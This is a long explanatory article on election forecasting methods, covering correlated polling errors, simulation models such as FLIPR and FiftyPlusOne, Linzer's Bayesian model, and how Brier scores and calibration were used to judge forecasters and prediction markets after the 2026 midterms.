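A published chance can also look too low for the lead in the polls. Whaley noted that Mary Peltola led by about 3 points in Alaska but had only a 63% chance of winning in Silver's forecast of October 16, 2026. An expected margin of 3 points would give 63% only if the standard deviation were 9 points. More likely, the forecast lowered the expected margin to about 2 points because Alaska leans Republican. That margin gives 63% with a standard deviation of 6 points.

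The formula also works for the House if the forecaster measures a party's lead from the national margin it needs for a majority. Two forecasting teams cited by Fisher estimated that Democrats needed to win the national vote by about 4 points in 2026. In August, FiftyPlusOne expected them to win it by 7 points, plus or minus 5, which is 3 points above that threshold. If the range covers 90% of outcomes, the standard deviation is also about 3 points, and the formula gives Democrats an 84% chance of a majority. FiftyPlusOne's full simulation gave 85%.

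The bell curve may make very large errors look too rare, so both models use curves with fatter tails. FiftyPlusOne uses a Student-t distribution and sets the fatness of its tails by the number of past elections used to fit the model, about ten. This lowers the chance of winning with an expected lead of one standard deviation only from 84% to 83%. But a candidate with an expected lead of three standard deviations loses about once in 150 elections instead of once in 740.

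### Why shared error decides control of a chamber

Suppose a party has a 60% chance in each of six Senate races. It can expect to win 3.6 of them on average, however the errors are related. Its chance of winning a majority depends heavily on whether they are independent:

| How errors in the six races are related | Wins all six | Wins at least three | Wins none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 82% | 0.4% |
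| Half of the variance shared | 22% | 69% | 8% |
| Identical | 60% | 60% | 40% |

If errors are identical in all six races, the party wins either all of them or none, so its chance of winning all six is the same as its chance of winning any given race. Shared errors therefore make a party much more likely to win all six seats but less likely to win at least three, because it can no longer count on wins in some states to offset losses in others.

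A forecaster who ignores errors shared between states will therefore usually underestimate the trailing party's chance. When Volkening and colleagues applied their infection model to the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump's chance of winning was about four times as high when errors were correlated between demographically similar states as when they were independent. An indexing mistake in an earlier version had matched the errors to the wrong states' demographics. Correcting it gave similar results, which suggests that including correlation mattered more than getting its exact pattern right.

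In *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, Morris (2026) calculated in mid-October how a typical polling error shared across states could affect that year's Senate results. He compared polling averages 18 days before each election with the results of competitive Senate races since 2000. The typical national miss was 3.7 points. Combined with some noise in each state, a miss of that size could leave Democrats with 47 to 56 seats, and they won 56.

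Morris's 3.7 points also help check the drift in the formula. His typical miss for final polls is 2.8 points, which implies about 2.4 points of drift in 18 days (√(3.7² − 2.8²) ≈ 2.4). The example's rate of 0.5 points per square-root day gives somewhat less, about 2.1 points. However, Morris's two figures cover different sets of races, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found little change in the accuracy of state polls over the last month.

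Researchers don't fully agree on how closely Senate races move together. Silver assumes they move together less in midterms than in presidential years, when the same two presidential candidates are on every ballot. He points to 2018, when Democrats did well nationally but lost Senate seats in rural states. A week before the 2026 election, *How Confident Can Election Forecasters Be About Who Controls the Senate?* (Stanley, 2026) described research from the University of California, Davis, and George Mason University finding that national forces increasingly decide Senate races. That makes a forecast of the chamber less certain than it looks, because more of the close seats will go to the same party.

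### Simulating the election

No simple formula gives the chance of winning a chamber when dozens of races have partly shared errors. Forecasters instead simulate the election many times, drawing a new set of errors each time. Both models run 40,000 simulations and divide the errors into levels:

| Level of error | FLIPR | FiftyPlusOne |
|---|---|---|
| National | One draw for drift and one for Election Day error | One draw for both chambers |
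| Chamber | | Separate draws for the House and the Senate |
| Similar places | Draws for demographic, religious and regional groups | Draws for regions and for groups of similar House districts |
| State | One draw for every race in the state | One draw for the state's House races |
| Single race | One draw for each race | One draw for each race, larger where polls are scarce or the sources disagree |

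The national error moves every race by about the same amount. A regional error might come from pollsters missing the same kind of voter across the Midwest. A state error could come from a popular candidate for governor who helps the party's other candidates, and a single-race error from a scandal or a weak opponent.

Suppose a forecaster expects Democrats to win the Senate races in Ohio by 3 points and Iowa by 1. In one simulation, the national error shifts both margins 2 points towards Republicans, and the Midwestern error shifts them 1 point further. The errors specific to each state add 1 point to the Democratic margin in Ohio and subtract 1 in Iowa. The Democrat therefore wins Ohio by 1 point (3 − 2 − 1 + 1) and loses Iowa by 3 (1 − 2 − 1 − 1). The forecaster does the same for every other race, counts the seats, and repeats the simulation with new errors. If Democrats win at least 51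 Senate seats in 28,400 of the 40,000 simulations, their chance of control is 71%.

With that many simulations, random variation typically moves a 71% chance by only about 0.2 percentage points. Running more would reduce this variation but would not correct a mistake in the expected leads or the assumed size of the errors.

FLIPR's demographic draws can produce more complicated patterns. In one simulation, Democrats might beat expectations among Hispanic voters but fall short among Catholics and in the Northeast. Silver wants a model that can produce maps like the one in 2022, when Republicans did unusually well in New York and New Jersey but not in most other states.

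Forecasters can also use simulations to estimate the chances of combinations of results. *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast* (Silver and McKown-Dawson, 2026) simulates the House, Senate and governors' races together to estimate, for example, the chance that Republicans lose the House but keep the Senate. If Silver's October 3 chances of 93% for a Democratic House and 71% for a Democratic Senate were independent, the chance of that split would be 27%. If Democrats could win the Senate only when they also won the House, the chance of that split would be 22%, and Democrats would have a 71% chance of winning both chambers instead of 66%.

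Forecasters can also count how often each state supplies the deciding seat in their simulations. In Silver's October 16 forecast, according to Whaley, Maine and Texas were each decisive in 12% of simulations, Ohio in 11%, and Iowa and Michigan in 10%. Kansas and Alaska together accounted for about another 16%. Kansas ended up supplying the Democrats' 51st seat, one of the less likely of these outcomes but well within the range of the simulations.

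### Linzer's model, which works back from Election Day

Before either of these models, the political scientist Drew Linzer combined fundamentals and polls in a single Bayesian calculation. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, a range of results that seem plausible before the polls come in, and narrows or moves that range as evidence arrives. Linzer (2013), in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*, set the prior on Election Day and then worked backwards:

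1. The result in each state equals a forecast from fundamentals, plus an error.
2. Opinion on any day equals opinion on the following day, plus a small random step.
3. Each poll equals opinion on the day of the poll, plus sampling error.

The model finds the paths of public opinion that fit both the polls and the prior. The polls largely determine the forecast on the day before the election, when opinion has little time left to change, while the prior counts for more when the election is months away. The model adjusts this balance itself, so the forecaster does not have to set weights for each week.

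Linzer also split opinion into a part specific to each state and a national part that affects every state and fades to zero by Election Day. The national part lets the model use polls from other states when a state has few of its own. Pollsters surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August 2008, so the model's early trend there came largely from the other 49 states. Because the national part fades, the model projects a recovery for a candidate who is running below the fundamentals forecast everywhere. Two months before the 2008 election, Barack Obama was below that forecast in most states, and the model projected that his support would rise.

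The forecaster has to decide how much to trust the prior and what to base it on. For the last ten weeks of 2008, Linzer chose a weak prior, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 5.6 points on a candidate's share in a close state, or 11 on the margin. He found that stronger priors gave misleadingly narrow ranges. Two months before the election, the model gave Obama a nearly certain victory with a prior based on the economy and the president's approval, but an 87% chance with one based only on past elections.

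One month before that election, the model's 90% range for Florida was plus or minus 2.6 points on Obama's share. That is a standard deviation of about 3.2 points on the margin, which would give a candidate leading by 5 points a 94% chance of winning, instead of the 84% in the example above. The range was narrow partly because Linzer assumed that the polls were right on average. His model allowed national opinion to move but did not allow for polls in many states being wrong in the same direction on Election Day. Until the last two weeks, the 90% ranges still contained the result in 80% to 90% of states. After that, they did so in fewer than 80%, which Linzer attributes mainly to states with few polls.

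A later version, built by pakremp (2016) for that year's presidential election, included national polls, house effects and polling errors that were correlated between states. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes The Economist's forecast, which also correlated changes in opinion, so that similar states tend to move together. When fitted to the 2016 polls, this model still overestimated Hillary Clinton's support in key Midwestern states because the polls there were wrong, but its wider ranges avoided the false certainty of a simple average.

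*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) describes a version of the same basic structure for 2024 that also corrects polls paid for by one party. For Congress, FiftyPlusOne instead fits separate models for polls, fundamentals and ratings, then uses their combined past errors to estimate how large the errors should be at each level.

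### Where the calculation breaks down

Forecasters have very few elections from which to estimate the size of shared error. FiftyPlusOne ran its model on every federal election from 2006 to 2024 and recorded about 100,000 errors, one for each seat in each week. That is plenty for estimating how much individual seats vary. But each election has only one national error on any given date, so the ten elections provide only ten for estimating shared error.

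Ten past errors give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the estimate is 3 points, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 5. Suppose a party would still win a majority after a national error of up to 3 points against it. Forecasters using the same ten errors could reasonably give that party a 93% chance of control, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points, or a 73% chance, assuming 5.

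Forecasters could use a longer record, as Ebanks, Katz and King do in *ElectIt*. Their academic model uses every House and Senate election since 1946, and they check its uncertainty by forecasting each past election from the ones before it. The longer record has about four times as many elections, but voters in the 1950s and 1960s split their tickets far more often than voters do now, so the older results may be a poor guide to how closely races move together today.

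In seats without polls, the forecaster has to estimate the polls as well as the result, which adds another source of error. Even if FiftyPlusOne's 9-point range for such House seats is a 95% margin of error, adding it to a total standard deviation of 5 points would reduce the chance of a candidate with a 5-point lead from 84% to about 77%. One set of equations also fills in the missing polls for hundreds of districts, so a wrong assumption about, say, rural incumbents would affect all of them together.

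Past errors also don't show how a new election will differ from earlier ones. For 2026, Silver Bulletin allowed for less drift, and it gave its error distribution thinner tails because recent elections had produced no huge outliers. Drift was small that autumn, but the national error on Election Day was more than 5 points. An error that large would occur in about 8% of elections if the standard deviation were 3 points, but in fewer than 1% if it were 2.

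Forecasters make some modelling choices by judgement. Heidemanns and colleagues built their table of correlations between states from past results and other data, replaced the negative values with zero, added a constant, and adjusted the details until the national and state swings looked reasonable. They acknowledged that the forecast was sensitive to such choices. They also left out some risks, including the death of a candidate and large numbers of uncounted postal votes.

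Forecasters have even less past data to guide them when a race has unusual candidates. In Montana's 2026 Senate race, the independent Seth Bodnar was polling far better than the Democratic nominee, so FiftyPlusOne treated Bodnar as the Republican's main challenger in some simulations and the Democrat in others. It had no past data for calculating what share of simulations each should get, so it set the split by judgement and disclosed this.

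## How far can the probabilities published at this stage be trusted?

Probabilities for single races have been fairly accurate in the available tests, and if anything, forecasters have slightly underestimated favourites' chances. The probability that a party will win a chamber is much harder to check because each election gives only one result per chamber. Most of the rankings published after the 2026 midterms favour the forecasters who were most confident in the Democrats.

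### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted, so that those given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If Democrats win half of all House seats, someone who gave them a 50% chance in every district would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't tell readers which districts Democrats were more likely to win.

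The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely winners from likely losers. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On October 3, 2026, FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 72% chance of winning the Senate and Decision Desk HQ gave them 54%. Democrats won, so the scores are:

- FiftyPlusOne: (1 − 0.72)² = 0.078
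- Decision Desk HQ: (1 − 0.54)² = 0.212

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If Republicans had kept the Senate, FiftyPlusOne would have scored 0.518 and Decision Desk HQ 0.292, which would have reversed their ranking.

Over many events, forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating the probability they believe is right. If a party has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21, while one who says 90% or 50% will average 0.25. Morris wrote in his review of the 2026 forecasts that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, but only a forecaster who is always certain and always right would score 0.

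### What one result can show

On the morning of the 2016 election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, the New York Times 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Donald Trump's win was therefore 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the Consortium's, which is strong evidence against the 99% figure. The result isn't evidence that 72% was right, since a forecast of 50% would have scored better.

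The 2026 Senate result is much weaker evidence about which forecast was better, because the forecasts were closer together. Silver gave Democrats a 71% chance on October 3, which made their win 1.3 times as likely as Decision Desk HQ's 54% did. A reader who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour Silver by about 57 to 43. If the true chance were 71% in every election, it would typically take about 50 federal elections, held over a century, before the results were 20 times as likely under a 71% forecast as under a 54% one.

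Forecasters can excuse a miss at any probability below 100% by pointing out that the unlikely outcome was still possible. In August 2026, a candidate lost in Wisconsin after traders on Kalshi had given them a 95% chance of winning, and Fortune (2026) quotes one of the company's founders replying that "5% is not 0%". That is correct, but to test whether Kalshi's probabilities are accurate, someone would have to collect many of its 95% favourites and check whether about one in 20 lost.

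A forecast can be partly checked without knowing the election result. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) points out that in a sound forecast, a party's chance should very rarely swing from 90% to below 10%. Because a sound forecast has no predictable trend, a party at 90% should later fall to 10% no more than one time in nine. A forecaster whose probabilities swing like that in campaign after campaign is overconfident.

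### Live records and backtests

FiveThirtyEight checked its past forecasts in *How Good Are FiveThirtyEight Forecasts?* (2023), measuring their calibration and how much they improved on an unskilled estimate based only on historical averages. The comparison matters because some elections are easy to predict. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.04 has removed 60% of the error if the unskilled estimate scores 0.10, but has added nothing if the unskilled estimate also scores 0.04.

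FiftyPlusOne had no record of its own before August 2026, so it tested its new model on old elections, using only the data available at the time. It found that candidates with a 75% chance in early August won about 82% of the time, which means the model was slightly underconfident at that stage. This may not hold five weeks before the election, when the model's margins of error are narrower. FiftyPlusOne also says that its 70% favourites win about 70% of the time, which would mean the model was not underconfident, but that figure may cover different dates.

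In the backtest, the favourite also lost in only 83 of 2,129 forecasts, and the Brier score was 0.029 for House seats and 0.049 for Senate seats. There was roughly one forecast per contested seat in the five elections from 2016 to 2024, so these are probably final forecasts. When FiftyPlusOne counted only races in which the leader had at least a 65% chance, the model had called eight House races and no Senate races wrong.

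Most of those races were easy. A forecaster who called 385 safe House seats correctly with complete certainty, and gave each party a 50% chance in the other 50, would also have a Brier score of 0.029, without any insight into the seats that decide the majority. The same problem affects Race to the WH's count of correct calls over two congressional elections. It ranked itself second of nine forecasters, behind FiveThirtyEight, with 97.24% of races right.

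A backtest can also make a model look more accurate than it is, because its designer already knows the results. FiftyPlusOne kept later results out of its calculations, but it still chose the model's rules knowing how past elections had turned out. For example, it gives polls extra weight when they disagree sharply with the fundamentals, and notes that this helped the model pick the Democrats who won Senate seats in Republican states in 2012. It also stopped using special elections as a predictor because they had worked only until 2018. These may be good decisions, but a forecaster in 2012 or 2018 couldn't have made them for those reasons. FiftyPlusOne acknowledges this and says that only future elections can prove the model.

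Live records avoid this problem but tend to be short. A forecaster at the Washington Examiner checked one group of state races in which the model's probabilities implied one or two upsets, and there was one, in Indiana. The Brier score for the whole set was about 0.05, similar to the score in FiftyPlusOne's Senate backtest, but the forecaster thought the sample was too small to draw firm conclusions about calibration.

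### Would it take decades to judge a forecaster?

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that nobody has enough data to say whether presidential forecasters are any good. They calculate how long it would take for a forecaster to have a 95% chance of having made more correct calls than a pundit who picks each winner by flipping a coin.

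| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the last four presidential elections correctly, which corresponds to the 75% row. The wait is long because luck has a large effect on results over a few elections. After one election, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level.

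Grimmer and colleagues assume that a party's true chance of winning is always 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020, and that one forecaster knows this. That forecaster would need 28 years to establish a better Brier score than a rival who always says 50%, 204 years if the rival always says 75%, and 2,588 years if the rival always says 85%.

Readers lose little by not knowing whether a forecast of 85% or one of 89% is better, because their average Brier scores would differ by only 0.0016. Not knowing which is better matters more when forecasters disagree as widely as they did about the Senate in 2026.

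Using state results shortens the wait less than one might hope. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of presidential elections in a world where FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. Even with Brier scores calculated across the states, it took 21 elections, or 84 years, to distinguish that model from The Economist's, and 14 elections to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, reissued unchanged every four years. The simulation also made the task easier than it really is by assuming that elections never change.

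Rankings of forecasting methods can reverse within a few elections. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the national presidential vote than the average forecast based on fundamentals in 2008 and 2012, but the fundamentals forecasts did better in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the two methods' average errors were nearly the same, at 0.9 and 1.0 points of vote share.

In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman (2024) objects that Grimmer and colleagues discarded most of the information by scoring only who won. Forecasters also predict margins, and good ones expected the lopsided results of 1984 and 1996, when giving each candidate an even chance would have been absurd. Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, replied with a similar proposal, to score forecasters by how far their predictions were from the vote and compare them with a pundit who assumes that each state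 will vote as it did last time.

Vote margins help distinguish between forecasts better than the winner alone. Suppose one forecaster expects Democrats to win the national vote by 8 points and another by 4, both with a standard deviation of 4 points, and Democrats win by 14. A Democratic win was only 1.2 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, but a 14-point win was about seven times as likely. Even so, Gelman agrees with Grimmer and colleagues that results alone will never be enough to rank the reasonable forecasts. They mainly disagree about whether forecasters have been shown to do better than a coin flip, and Gelman has the better argument on that question.

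### Do hundreds of congressional seats solve the problem?

Congressional forecasters can point to 435 House races and about 35 Senate races every two years. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success in those races would prove much about presidential forecasts, since presidential elections pose problems of their own. Someone who wants to know about congressional forecasts needn't worry about that. But seats in the same year share errors, and the formula that Grimmer and colleagues use for states applies equally to them:

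variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Here *T* is the number of elections, *N* is the number of races in each, σ² is the variance for a single race, and ρ is the correlation between races in whether the forecaster gets them right. Adding races to each election shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the second requires more elections.

The formula can be turned into the number of independent races that one year's results are worth. The correlations below are illustrative.

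| Races forecast in one year | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 13 | 8 |
| 435 | 435 | 19 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.1, forecasting the whole House provides barely more evidence than forecasting only the Senate. Either still provides far more than forecasting the presidency, which gives a single result per year.

FiftyPlusOne's midsummer result is an example. Suppose the model gave 20 candidates in each of ten elections a chance of about 75%. If all 200 races were independent, the standard error would be about 3 points, and a winning rate of 82% would be good evidence of underconfidence. If races in the same election had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the 7-point gap could easily be luck.

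Counting favourites of both parties together can also hide a shared error. For example, a forecast might give ten Democrats and ten Republicans each a 70% chance of winning their races in a year when the polls understate support for Democrats. If all ten Democrats win but only four of the Republicans do, the favourites have won 14 of 20 races, exactly 70%. The forecast looks perfectly calibrated even though it badly underestimated Democrats and overestimated Republicans. Checking each party separately would reveal the error.

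Seat results are therefore much better evidence for the published chances in single races than for the chance of controlling a chamber. Control also depends on the size of the error shared across races, so a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on individual seats and still be far off on the chance of control.

Small differences between forecasters' scores mean little for the same reason. In an older ranking on Political Wire, apparently for the 2014 midterms, the fourth- through seventh-place forecasters had Brier scores between 0.032 and 0.043. If the ranking covered that year's 36 Senate races, the whole gap could have come from one race in which one forecaster gave the loser an 80% chance and another gave 50%.

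### Models, raters and markets in autumn 2026

Among eight forecasters and the prediction markets, Morris ranked Silver Bulletin first overall in 2026 on six measures of accuracy and his own FiftyPlusOne second. The table compares his final chamber scores with scores calculated from the probabilities three forecasters gave on October 3, a month before the election.

| Forecaster | House, October 3 | House, final | Senate, October 3 | Senate, final |
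|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.212 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Polymarket | | 0.003 | | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | | 0.004 | | 0.060 |

FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin swapped places in the ranking of Senate forecasts between October and Election Day because of a few percentage points in their probabilities. Democrats won both chambers, so on every date the forecaster who gave them the highest chance has the best score. Someone who gave Democrats a 100% chance of winning both in August would have scored better than every forecaster.

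Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's chamber forecasts beat Kalshi's prices on all 95 days from August 1 to Election Day. They beat Polymarket's on all 95 days in the Senate and 93 in the House. The daily wins over Kalshi aren't independent, because the model was more confident in the Democrats than Kalshi's traders throughout, so a chamber's result decided all 95 comparisons at once. If Republicans had won the Senate, the model would have lost to Kalshi there on every day. Suppose the Democrats' true chance was 60%, and the model put it at 72% and the market at 59%. The market would have been almost exactly right, but the model would still have had a 60% chance of beating it on every day of the campaign.

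Morris has a stake in the ranking because he built one of the models and sells access to its data. His averages for the campaign also begin in late May, more than two months before FiftyPlusOne published its forecast on August 3, so the early part is closer to a backtest than a live record.

Models and markets disagreed only slightly around the end of September. In mid-September, Kalshi gave Democrats a 59% chance of winning both chambers, which implied at least a 59% chance of winning the Senate, while Silver's main model gave them 65%. On September 21, Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, described the markets as perhaps a little less bullish on Democrats than Silver's model. Traders still thought Democrats were more likely to win Texas or Alaska than Republicans were to win Michigan. He concluded that traders basically believed the polls and added little to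 them.

Race ratings are harder to score, because the score depends on how someone else converts the labels into probabilities. Morris's corrected House ratings of September 18 get a Brier score of 0.029, which is worse than Silver's in early October but better than Decision Desk HQ's. The choice of conversion can matter more than the ratings. The final Senate labels score 0.144 when Morris and Marriner read them literally, much worse than the markets, and 0.058 when they convert them using past results, about the same as the markets.

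### What outside scorers found

The New York Times compared the 2026 forecasts itself and found that markets did no better than forecasts for most of the race but did better near Election Day, as forecasts and polls became stale (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that the Times scored only individual races, from 90 days before the election onwards, and ranked FiftyPlusOne first over the whole period. Markets overtook it in the final days. This comparison is better evidence than the chamber scores because it covers many races and comes from an outside scorer. But all the races were in one year, when Democrats beat expectations almost everywhere, so confidence in Democrats improved scores here too.

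In Morris's own race-by-race figures, FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on 94 of 95 days in Senate races, but the markets had a slight edge in House races for much of the summer, before FiftyPlusOne caught up in the autumn.

The markets' late advantage also appears in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026). McClure scored forecasts made the day before the election for 415 House races and got 0.0249 for Polymarket and 0.0285 for Silver's model. He estimated the random error in that difference by repeatedly redrawing races from his list. The gap was about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive. His method treats races as independent, but the three districts with the largest differences were all in North Carolina, which suggests they weren't. The evidence for Polymarket is therefore weaker than 1.5 standard errors implies. In 289 of the 415 districts, the two sources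 were practically indistinguishable.

The ranking was different for Senate races on the same day, though Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasters. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covered 16 races and reported scores of 0.086 for the forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, where lower is better. About two fifths of the gap came from Iowa, where the forecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and traders gave him 43%. Neither comparison provides much evidence about forecasts made five weeks earlier.

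The best evidence on markets at this stage of a campaign comes from Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?*, which examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that prices pointed to the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Polymarket scored lower than Kalshi largely because it had more bets on trivia, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for that, the two no longer differed significantly, but PredictIt was still more accurate. These percentages don't measure calibration, because even a well-calibrated exchange should be right less often if many of its bets are evenly balanced.

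Their findings on how prices moved are more useful to someone watching a market in early October. The prices of a Harris win and a Trump win should add up to a dollar, but they didn't on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Prices for the same candidate also differed between exchanges, and the presidential market often overreacted to news and then partly reversed. Earlier work by Erikson and Wlezien, which Gelman cites, found that polls predicted results better than market prices did once the researchers adjusted for the tendency of large leads to shrink. A sudden jump in a market price five weeks before an election, without new polls to explain it, is therefore weak evidence that a party's chances have changed.
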